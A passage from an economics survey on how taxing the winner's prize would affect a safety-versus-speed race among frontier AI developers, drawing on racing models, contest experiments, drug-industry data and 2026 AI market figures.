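Arriving earlier also adds to the cumulative hazard. In Gan's notation, V is not the prize but the cumulative hazard that a month of delay would save if every lab delayed. A single lab controls only 1/N of it. Setting V/N equal to the two gains and multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + k(N−1)q

The right side is the reduction in hazard that a lab requires to accept another month of delay. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, k = 0.075 and q = 0.5, it is 8.3 percent a month. If the labs could agree on a common speed, they would require only 0.25 percent, because waiting would not put any of them behind the others.

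### Taxing one part of the profit

Gan does not discuss taxes, but his results for different values of q and k show what a tax on the contested prize would do. In his main case, the contested prize is worth as much as the three uncontested stakes together. A 67 percent tax on the prize alone would reduce its value to a third of theirs, lowering q from 0.50 to 0.25. Research would then fall from 50 to 8.4 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 48.7 percent.

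The table gives other rates. The tax rates in the second and fourth rows are those that lead to outcomes Gan reports.

| Tax on the contested prize | q | Hazard reduction demanded per month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 32% | 0.41 | 6.8% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 67% | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
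| 85% | 0.13 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common speed, no tax | | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a 100% tax on the contested prize does not slow the labs to the speed they would choose together, because each lab still takes into account only a third of the hazard its own research creates.

The 67 percent tax has slightly more effect than removing one of the three labs. With one lab removed, the other two would spend 11 percent of their computing power on research and face a 53 percent risk. Forcing all three labs to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power would lower the risk only to 54 percent, because they would respond by racing harder.

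A tax on the uncontested stake alone has the opposite effect, because it leaves the labs with less to lose in a catastrophe but as much to gain by winning. A 17 percent tax raises research to 75 percent of computing power. A 67 percent tax raises q to 0.75, and the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. The takeoff period then shrinks to less than 15 months and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. A legislature could make this mistake without noticing, for instance by taxing labs' ordinary business while exempting income from a breakthrough.

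If a government could tax only one of the labs, most of the benefit would disappear. If the tax led that lab to cut its research to 10 percent, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 46 percent, and the risk would be 68 percent. If all three cut to 10 percent, the risk would be 52 percent.

What happens to the revenue matters as well. There are several ways to lower q to 0.25:

| Who receives the revenue | Tax rate on the contested prize |
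|---|---|
| The government keeps it | 67% |
| All three labs share it equally | 50% |
| The two losing labs share it | 33% |

Returning the tax revenue to the labs gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. Paying it only to the losers also narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the tax lowers the winner's payoff while the payment raises the losers'. For this to work, the labs would have to believe that the winner would pay the tax, which may be hard if winning makes a company more powerful than the governments that tax it.

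### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's calibration is illustrative. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose k to make the model produce that result. The data do not show how much a month's lead is worth to a real lab.

The effect of the tax also depends on q, which Gan assumed too. Only the product of k and q determines the labs' speed before the tax, so a larger q with a smaller k would fit equally well. If q were 0.75 and k were 0.05, the same 67 percent tax on the contested prize would lower the right side of the racing condition to 5.8 percent instead of 4.5. If the labs had nothing except the contested prize, a tax on it would be a tax on everything and would change nothing. (Whether frontier AI has a single contested prize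 at all is a separate question.)

Gan repeats the analysis for a race that carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. A month of delay then reduces the risk much less, so a weaker contest is enough to explain why the labs don't wait. They would wait only if each month of delay cut the risk by at least 1.7 percent, and the implied value of k is so small that a year's lead improves a lab's odds by only about 12 percent. The 67 percent tax would lower this threshold to 1.2 percent. Taxing away the whole contested prize would cut research to 5.2 percent of computing power and the risk to about 10 percent, compared with a risk of 4 percent under a common speed.

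At still lower risks, the contest matters less. Below about 12 percent, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize for arriving first, because they would rather have their money sooner and each ignores most of the hazard it creates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Someone who shares that view and accepts the rest of the calibration should expect a tax on the prize to do little.

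The model also holds each lab's research share constant, fixes safety spending and leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race. A lab that could see a rival pulling ahead might behave quite differently, as in the races with several stages.

### When a disaster destroys more than taxable profit

The owners of an AI company presumably care about surviving as well as about their profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms lose only profit in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. A proportional tax would then make caution relatively more valuable, because it shrinks profits but not the other losses.

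*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the trade-off between speed and safety in a way that makes it easy to calculate. Each of n teams has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first advanced AI. It succeeds with probability equal to its s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

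A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 1−e if another team does and 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and abilities are spread evenly between zero and μ. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two balance when

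s = μ/(en)

or the teams choose complete safety if this exceeds one. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

A tax enters through e. Let a be what a team gains from avoiding a disaster whoever wins, and b the taxable profit from winning. Then e = b/(a+b), and a tax on the profit changes it to

e = (1−t)b/[a + (1−t)b]

If a is zero, teams care only about profit, so e is 1 at any tax rate and the tax is neutral. If a is positive, the tax lowers e and the teams take more care. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams and μ = 1.

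| | Teams care only about profit (a = 0, b = 100) | Teams also value survival (a = 20, b = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% tax, government keeps the revenue | 50% | 33% |
| 25% tax, loser receives the revenue | 25% | 0% |

Sharing the revenue works even if teams care only about profit, because a disaster would destroy the loser's share. The risk of zero in the last cell depends on the model's assumption that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. But Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases they study, including when teams know their own ability or everyone's.

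Sharing revenue can remove only the part of e that comes from financial stakes. It would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival state's AI for military reasons.

### A disaster that happens whoever wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the prospect of disaster makes a team more careful, because if it wins, its own recklessness causes the disaster. But that prospect gives the team little reason to leave the race if a rival would take the same risk.

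Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that a firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though each expects to lose from achieving it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

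Suppose the winner earns 100 million if there is no disaster, a disaster costs every firm 300 million, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent whoever wins. The winner then expects 80 million in profit and 60 million in losses, a net gain of 20 million. A 50 percent tax on the profit turns this into an expected net loss of 20 million, so a firm without rivals would abandon the project. But a firm whose rival will finish the project anyway stays in, because it faces the expected loss of 60 million whether or not it wins, and winning would earn it an expected 40 million after tax.

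The tax gives the firm more reason to be careful. If the firm has an even chance of winning, making its own system one percentage point safer is worth 2 million before the tax and 1.75 million after it. Raising its chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 0.8 million before the tax and 0.4 million after it, so the tax makes safety more valuable relative to winning. If a disaster cost the firm only its profit, the tax would halve both values and the firm would make the same choice as before.

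Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding firms increases both speed and risk, so a tax that kept some firms out could make the race safer even if the others behaved the same way. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who threaten everyone's survival if their activity passes an unknown threshold, and finds that additional players reduce recklessness. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so a tax that exempted that player would presumably achieve nothing.

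A tax on what firms spend, or one that leaves them short of cash, can do harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. When there are few firms, it can also make the result safer, because firms put some of the money into safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and also supporting those that remain.

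### Deciding when to deploy

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks when one of two rivals would deploy a powerful AI if waiting made it safer. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the rival gets a share S. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. A country or company wants to be first once V exceeds

I/[(1−2S)π]

The loss D does not affect the choice between deploying first and following, because the follower suffers it too. Tan concludes that even a very severe disaster does not deter either side. His "suicide region" is the range of values in which each side would rather deploy first than follow, even though the leader expects a loss.

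A gross tax at rate t multiplies the threshold value at which each side wants to be first by 1/(1−t). If deployment costs 100 billion, the AI is safe with probability 0.8 and the winner takes everything, the threshold is 125 billion without the tax and 250 billion with a 50 percent tax. The tax raises the threshold only because deployment costs money. If firms could deduct that cost with full refunds for losses, the threshold would return to 125 billion.

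Giving the loser a quarter of the prize also raises the threshold to 250 billion, so a 25 percent tax paid to the loser has the same effect as a 50 percent tax that the government keeps. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither would want to be first at any value, since the follower would get the same share without paying for deployment. Tan sees sharing the prize as a way to restore the value of waiting, but it could also turn the race into a waiting game, as large rewards for imitators do in patent races.

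All this assumes that the two sides are equally careful. Tan also considers a side that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This gives it a further reason to be first, worth D times the difference in the probability of safety. If a disaster would cost it 3 trillion and it thinks its own AI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe, that reason is worth 150 billion. Because this is more than the cost of deployment, it would want to be first even if the government took the entire prize.

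## What experiments and industry data show

Most predictions about taxing the winner rest on the claim that firms spend more when the prize is larger. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter sets the prize and sees what each contestant spends. Data from real industries are harder to interpret because, as Sheremeta (2018) points out in *Experimental Research on Contests*, researchers outside the laboratory usually observe only a contestant's performance, which also depends on ability and luck.

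### Spending rises with the prize, but people spend too much

Sheremeta's review finds that total effort increases with the prize in raffles and tournaments. In contests with several stages, total effort also increases with intermediate rewards. Contestants who care only about money should react the same way whether an experimenter cuts the prize or a government taxes it, so these results support the basic prediction that a gross prize tax reduces effort.

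Entry also responds in the predicted direction. In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) let people choose between a contest and an outside option. When the prize was larger, more people entered and they spent more. Contestants earned more than the outside option when the prize was large and less when it was small, whereas free entry should make the two choices equally profitable. Entry may respond too weakly to the prize. If so, a heavy tax would leave more firms in a race than the free-entry formula predicts, and some of them would be better off leaving. *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* varied the outside option instead and found that fewer people entered when it was better.

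The amounts people spend fit the theory much less well. Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory raffle in 1989, with pairs of subjects competing for $8. The theory predicted that each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) covers 30 such studies, 28 of which found significant overspending. The median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, two firms competing for 100 million would spend 43 million each instead of 25 million, and three or more firms would together spend more than the prize.

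In *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) found less overspending in tournaments, where the contestant with the highest sum of effort and luck wins, than in raffles and all-pay auctions.

The excess also grows with the number of rivals. Lim and colleagues, cited in Sheremeta's 2013 survey, found an excess of 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. The table converts these figures into shares of the prize.

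| Contestants | Predicted spending, each | Actual spending, each | Actual spending, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 30% | 121% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 293% |

Each person spent about a third of the prize, and this hardly changed with the number of rivals. In theory, contestants in a raffle spend more when rivals leave, which partly offsets the fall in total spending when a tax reduces entry. If firms behaved like the people in the experiment, a tax that cut the number of contestants from four to two would reduce total spending by more than the raffle formula predicts.

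### Why people overspend, and what that means for a tax

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In Sheremeta's 2010 experiment, groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120 and then once for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent of the subjects spent money in the last contest, and they tended to have spent more in the earlier ones, although the correlation was only 0.31.

No government can tax the pleasure of winning, so a prize tax reduces spending by less than it would if firms valued only the money. Suppose this pleasure accounts for the whole 72 percent excess in the two-firm raffle. Winning is then worth 172 million to each firm, of which 100 million is money. A 50 percent gross prize tax reduces the total value to 122 million, and each firm cuts its spending from 43 million to 30.5 million, a fall of 29 percent instead of 50.

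A refundable profit tax would no longer be neutral, because it would not tax the pleasure of winning. At 50 percent, the government would pay half of each firm's costs and take half of the prize money, and each firm would raise its spending from 43 million to 61 million.

Another explanation is that people make mistakes, and that those with more money to spend can make larger ones. Sheremeta tested this with four contestants and a prize of 120, where theory predicted that each would spend 22.5. Subjects who received 60 to spend used 29.3 on average, while those who received 40 used 21. Both budgets were large enough to cover the predicted amount. The subjects with 60 were also richer, which may have made them more willing to spend. Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, describe a more complicated pattern in the same 30 studies,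 with overspending that first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize.

If budgets drive spending, a tax that the winner pays years later will affect spending less than the theory predicts, and a tax collected during the race will affect it more. It is unclear how far this applies to companies. A firm that regularly spends more than it can win will run out of money, which presumably encourages some restraint. But executives are spending other people's money and may enjoy winning as much as anyone.

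### What drug companies do when the market grows

Pharmaceutical research is the best-studied real case, because the number of patients with a disease can change for reasons that have nothing to do with science. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the aging of the American population, which shrank the market for young people's drugs and enlarged the market for middle-aged people's. A 1 percent increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

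Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used newer revenue data and estimated a much weaker response. They found that 1 percent more expected revenue leads to 0.23 percent more new drugs. On average, each additional drug required about $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

If a prize tax at rate t has the same effect as shrinking the market by the share t, this elasticity of 0.23 implies that the tax multiplies the number of new drugs by (1−t)^0.23. A 36 percent tax would reduce the number of new drugs by 10 percent and lengthen the average time between them by 11 percent. For a 50 percent tax, the figures would be 15 and 17 percent. In Loury's race with a fixed number of firms, this matches an exponent a of 0.23, which would mean that extra spending speeds up research only a little.

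With Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4, a 10 percent tax would eliminate a third of new drugs, and a 50 percent tax would eliminate 94 percent. The second figure is not credible, because it applies an estimate from gradual demographic change to the loss of half the market. But the two studies' elasticities differ so much that the choice between them matters more than the choice of race model.

The conversion is rough even if 0.23 is right, because the prize is profit and the elasticity refers to revenue. If making and selling a drug costs 30 percent of its revenue, a 50 percent tax on revenue leaves the company with $20 of every $100 in sales instead of $70. The prize falls by 71 percent, and new drugs would fall by about 25 percent instead of 15. A profit tax that let companies deduct research costs would have a smaller effect.

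Total research should respond less to a tax on every drug than research on a single disease responds to a change in that disease's profitability. When one disease becomes more profitable, companies can move scientists to it from other diseases, but a tax on every drug gives them no such reason to move. The studies also count new drugs without measuring how soon the first one arrived. If a tax mostly eliminated the fourth and fifth treatments for the same condition, patients would lose less than the count suggests.

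### Followers give up later than the theory predicts

In the models of multistage races, firms work hardest when they are level, and a follower that is far enough behind quits. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a race without luck, similar to the one by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in which firms take one or two steps at a time. Their 94 subjects played 470 races in pairs.

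The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money. In each round, a player could gain no points for free, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point by learning from the other. Each player could see the rival's position. In equilibrium, players who are level both choose two points. A player who is two or more points behind stops investing, and the leader then chooses one point per round.

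Players generally followed this pattern. Level players gained an average of about 1.7 points per round from their own effort, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But only 62 percent of individual choices matched the equilibrium, and mismatches were most common when one player had a small lead. The table shows how often players chose each level of effort.

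| Position | No effort | Low effort | High effort | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% | None |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% | None |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% | None |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% | Low |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% | Low |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% | Low |

A follower who was two points behind usually sprinted instead of giving up, and the leader usually sprinted to stay ahead. When one player started the longer races with a two-point lead, this sprinting cost the pair 20 percent of the money they could have earned together, although the equilibrium predicts no loss. When they started level, they lost 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent. Play came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the sprinting probably came from inexperience.

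Kassab and Xie never changed the prize, so their experiment does not test a tax, but their model does predict the effect of one. The equilibrium requires half the prize to be worth more than the 4.8 that a player spends by racing at full effort from the start. Half the prize was 10, so a gross tax of up to 52 percent would change nothing for players who were level or at least two points apart. Real players would probably respond more gradually. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues in which people in races without a finish reacted less to the details of the game than the equilibrium predicts. A model that allowed for mistakes fit better. In such a model, followers become more likely to quit as the tax rate rises, but there is no single rate at which they all quit.

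Other experiments give mixed results. In 2002, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with luck and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, contrary to the prediction. A 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues on step-by-step innovation supported the theory more. Stronger competition in the product market made level firms invest more and lagging firms invest less. Sheremeta's 2018 review also reports good support for the claim that weaker contestants hold back against stronger ones. In an all-pay auction, a tax on only the stronger firm removes this discouragement.

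Industry data give less support to the idea that firms watch their rivals closely. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, studied individual research programs at ten large drug companies. After they controlled for scientific opportunities that all the companies could see, a company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals' investment. Companies also tended to succeed when their rivals did, as one would expect if they learned from each other. For firms like these, a single-firm model may predict the effect of a tax about as well as a race model does.

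In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found signs of racing among disk drive makers between 1971 and 1988, but the firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. This contradicts models in which followers slow down or quit. It fits better with models of step-by-step innovation, where firms can always compete for the next generation and a follower may do more research the further behind it is. A tax that would drive followers out of a race for a single patent might only slow them in such an industry.

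### Competition and the quality of protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how the race for priority affects the quality of scientists' work, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It suits the question unusually well because it records objective measures of how accurately each structure fits the experimental data, and dates that show how long the work took.

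Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. On average, the structures that looked most important attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately.

Hill and Stein checked whether high-potential structures are lower quality simply because important proteins are harder to work with. They looked at scientists in large structural genomics projects, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a structure's potential and lower quality was much weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong.

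The comparison is about as close as real data come to a tax on the contested prize alone. Both groups value good work, but the group with less to gain from being first takes more care. A proportional tax on all the rewards of a discovery would not reproduce this difference. In another paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a priority race still published most of the time and received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. Scientists may therefore rush even when the loser keeps most of the reward.

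### An experiment on unsafe development

Safety is harder to observe than accuracy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied it with an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

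Unsafe choices exposed the winner, but not the loser, to a setback that would wipe out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their attitudes to risk in a separate gamble did not predict their choices. The group with a 10 percent risk, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

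The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development roughly doubled after the rival had done so in the previous round. This finding was exploratory, like all the others about the course of the race, but it was consistent across the statistical models.

The evidence for the title's claim is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, with a p-value of 0.048 in one of the two fullest models and 0.113 in the other. But when a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, being ahead was estimated to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely. In a simpler model that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, less careful.

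The experiment also does not show that racing itself made people reckless. Everyone had a rival and competed for the same prize, so there is no group facing less competition to compare them with. Unsafe development paid better in every round, which gave people a reason to choose it even if they did not care about winning.

The predicted effect of a tax can be calculated from the payoffs. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and players consider only two plans, always safe and always unsafe. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is also always unsafe expects 6.8 units, while one who is always safe loses the race but keeps 5.4 units from the individual rounds, so being unsafe is the better choice. A 50 percent tax on the final prize alone lowers the 6.8 units to 4.3 and makes being safe the better choice, as does any rate above 28 percent. A 50 percent tax on all earnings halves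 both amounts, so being unsafe remains the better choice.

With a maximum risk of 60 percent, by contrast, the unsafe player would still expect 7.2 units even if the government took the entire prize, so no tax on the prize would make safety the better reply. But the participants treated risks of 60 and 90 percent alike, which is a reason to doubt that they would respond to a tax as precisely as this calculation assumes. If they mostly copied each other, a rule that stopped the first unsafe move might reduce unsafe play more than a change in the prize would.

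The experiment also leaves out the danger that some races pose to everyone, since a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. If a disaster would destroy both players' earnings, a careful player would gain less from their own caution, and people might well choose differently.

### Too little research on average

The best-known evidence on research spending as a whole indicates that firms spend too little. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to measure spillovers and business stealing separately.

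The method works because two companies can use similar technology without selling similar products. The researchers measured how close companies were in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries in which they made their sales. They then estimated how much a company gained when companies with similar technology did more research, and how much it lost when its competitors did. To estimate causal effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

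Both effects were real, but the spillovers were much larger. An extra dollar of research earned a return of about 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the company that paid for it. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and estimated the ratio of social to private returns at about four to one. On these figures, the average company should receive a subsidy.

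The average social return to research can exceed the private return even if some races call for a tax rather than a subsidy. Suppose 90 percent of research spending goes to projects in which an extra dollar is worth 2.8 times as much to society as to the firm, and the other 10 percent goes to races in which it is worth only half as much. The average ratio is then about 2.6, the same as in the 2013 study. A tax that halved the winner's prize would be right for the races, while a general subsidy would increase the overspending on them.

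A close race can easily be such an exception. In the earlier example with three firms and a 5 percent interest rate, the right tax fell to zero only when society valued the discovery nine times as highly as the winner did. To reach the average ratio of 2.6, society would have to value it more than 23 times as highly. That might be true of a basic discovery that many industries can use, but probably not of a product whose maker can charge customers for most of its value.

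The estimates also rely on changes in companies' sales, productivity and market value. They miss much of the benefit to customers, which would strengthen the case for a subsidy, and harm from products that firms release too early, which would weaken it.

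## How well the models fit frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. How a prize tax would affect them depends on whether there is one prize to win, whether an early lead lasts, what limits their spending and what they want besides profit. Evidence from 2026 covers all four questions, but much of it is about test scores and usage, while the economic models are about profits.

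### No single finish line so far

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but in AI the lead changed hands repeatedly in 2026 and the developers that fell behind kept competing. To compare AI models, the testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one Intelligence Index, while the website Arena asks users to choose between two anonymous answers and turns the votes into scores.

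| Date in 2026 | Measure | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| April | Intelligence Index | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), tied |
| 27 October | Intelligence Index, new version | Claude Opus 5.5, 58; GPT-6 Astra, 57; GPT-6.1 Sol, 55 |
| 28 October | Intelligence Index, new version | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59; Claude Opus 5.5, 58; GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| 9–15 November | Arena | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526; Gemini 4 Argon, 1,522; Muse Wonder (Meta), 1,511; Claude Opus 5.5, 1,507 |

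*Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports the April tie. *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), from the technology blog 老编聊科技, gives the October scores, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the November votes.

Google fell well behind between April and October. It released no new model above its smaller Flash series for more than seven months. Then, on 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points above Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In the multistage race models, a follower that far behind would have quit. Google's return looks more like step-by-step innovation, where a firm that loses one round can compete for the next, although Google caught up in one jump.

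Which company leads also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon had the best score on only four of the index's nine tests. Opus 5.5 did better as a coding agent, and models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot did better in a test of office work. A developer can therefore lose the overall lead and still have the best product for some customers.

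These scores cover only the AI models that companies have shown to outsiders. Developers can have stronger ones in-house. Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay before rivals see new capabilities makes a slow pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The race may also have a finish line further ahead, such as an AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, which is where Gan's model ends.

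### How the market divides

Usage is spread widely among providers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19 percent of usage and every other provider had less than 16 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, was about 1,150. U.S. authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. Nine equal firms would have nearly the same index, and in a raffle they would together spend 89 percent of the prize, compared with 67 percent for three equal firms.

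OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they chose a service that makes switching easy, and the data leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer. Usage is also a poor guide to revenue. Chinese developers had about 66 percent of usage and American ones 33 percent, but the Chinese models are often much cheaper. One of them, GLM-5.2, costs about a sixth as much as leading proprietary models, according to Matsuoka (2026) in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. If the average gap were that large, American developers would collect three quarters of the revenue from a third of the usage. A tax would fall on profits, which could be even more concentrated.

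GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Matsuoka writes that it equals or beats proprietary models on long coding tasks. User votes are less favorable to Chinese models in general. In IT之家's November ranking, the best of them was 39 points behind the leader, Carbon. On the usual scale for such scores, it would win about 44 percent of votes against Carbon. Neither figure measures how many months behind the Chinese developers are, but customers can evidently get something close to the best model without paying the leader's price.

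### What an early lead is worth

Gan fitted k, his measure of what a month's lead is worth, to an assumed pace of research and not to customer data. At his value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The three labs then put 50 percent of their computing power into research. If k were half as large, they would put in 8 percent, and if it were twice as large, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

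Some facts suggest that customers switch easily. Google launched Argon at half price, which makes sense if a discount can win customers from rivals. Matsuoka describes software that sends most requests to the cheapest model that can handle them. But he lists reasons for customers to stay, including long contracts, regulatory requirements and the cost of switching. He treats easy switching and loyalty as alternative scenarios and doesn't estimate which is closer to the truth.

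To estimate k, a researcher would need to know how long each developer was ahead and what it later earned from the customers it won in that time. Simply comparing leads with earnings would mislead, because a well-run company may both release earlier and sell better. Delays unrelated to product quality, such as a late chip delivery or a slow grid connection for a data center, would give a more convincing estimate.

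If such a delay sets one of two otherwise equal developers back by six months, the other should win 61 percent of the contested business when k is 0.075 and 71 percent when k is 0.15. The researcher would have to keep tracking customers after the late model arrived, because if most of them then switched to it, the lead was worth little more than six months of sales.

An estimate of k would also determine q, the contested prize's share, because Gan's calibration fixes only the product of k and q. But an estimate based on today's chatbots and coding tools might not apply to a later contest over AI that can replace whole research departments.

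### A prize that grows with spending

The contest models hold the prize fixed. In AI, more research produces systems that can do more kinds of work, so the developers' spending probably enlarges the market they are competing for. Anthropic has put its potential market at $30 trillion, a figure that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) treats as boasting.

A growing prize makes spending more sensitive to a tax. Suppose that in a raffle with n identical firms the prize is V = vX^b, where X is total spending, v is a constant, and b lies between 0 and 1. Each firm keeps spending until the last dollar earns a dollar, which gives

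X = [(1−t)v(n−1+b)/n]^(1/(1−b))

When b is zero, this is the ordinary raffle and a 50 percent gross tax halves spending. When b is 0.2, the same tax cuts spending by 58 percent, and when b is 0.5, it cuts spending by 75 percent and also halves the prize. When b is above zero, the tax harms society more than it does in the raffle, because some of the lost spending would have created something new. Nobody knows what b is for AI. A 23-point jump on an index shows that models improved, but not how much more customers will pay for them.

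### Research that spreads to rivals

Most race models assume that each firm keeps its research to itself. But AI research leaks, because companies publish some findings, researchers change jobs, and developers can train cheap models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). Matsuoka estimates that a leading training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, roughly 40 times what it costs to reproduce the previous generation's abilities from open models. He expects the leading run to cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, and the reproduction about $5 million.

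Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also speeds up the rest of the field. Staff are another channel, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and Amodei describes the labs as competing for the same recruits.

The effect on the race depends on how quickly the knowledge spreads. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research brings the danger closer for everyone, including itself, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. If labs publish after a delay, a lab has a head start during that delay, and part of the race returns. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

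If a leading developer earns high profits only until others copy its model, faster copying shrinks the prize much as a tax does. If the copiers don't pay the tax, perhaps because they are abroad or give their models away, the tax further narrows the gap in profit between leading and copying. In Doraszelski's model of a patent race, taxing only the winner caused a longer delay than taxing both the winner and the imitator.

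### When chips and power set the limit

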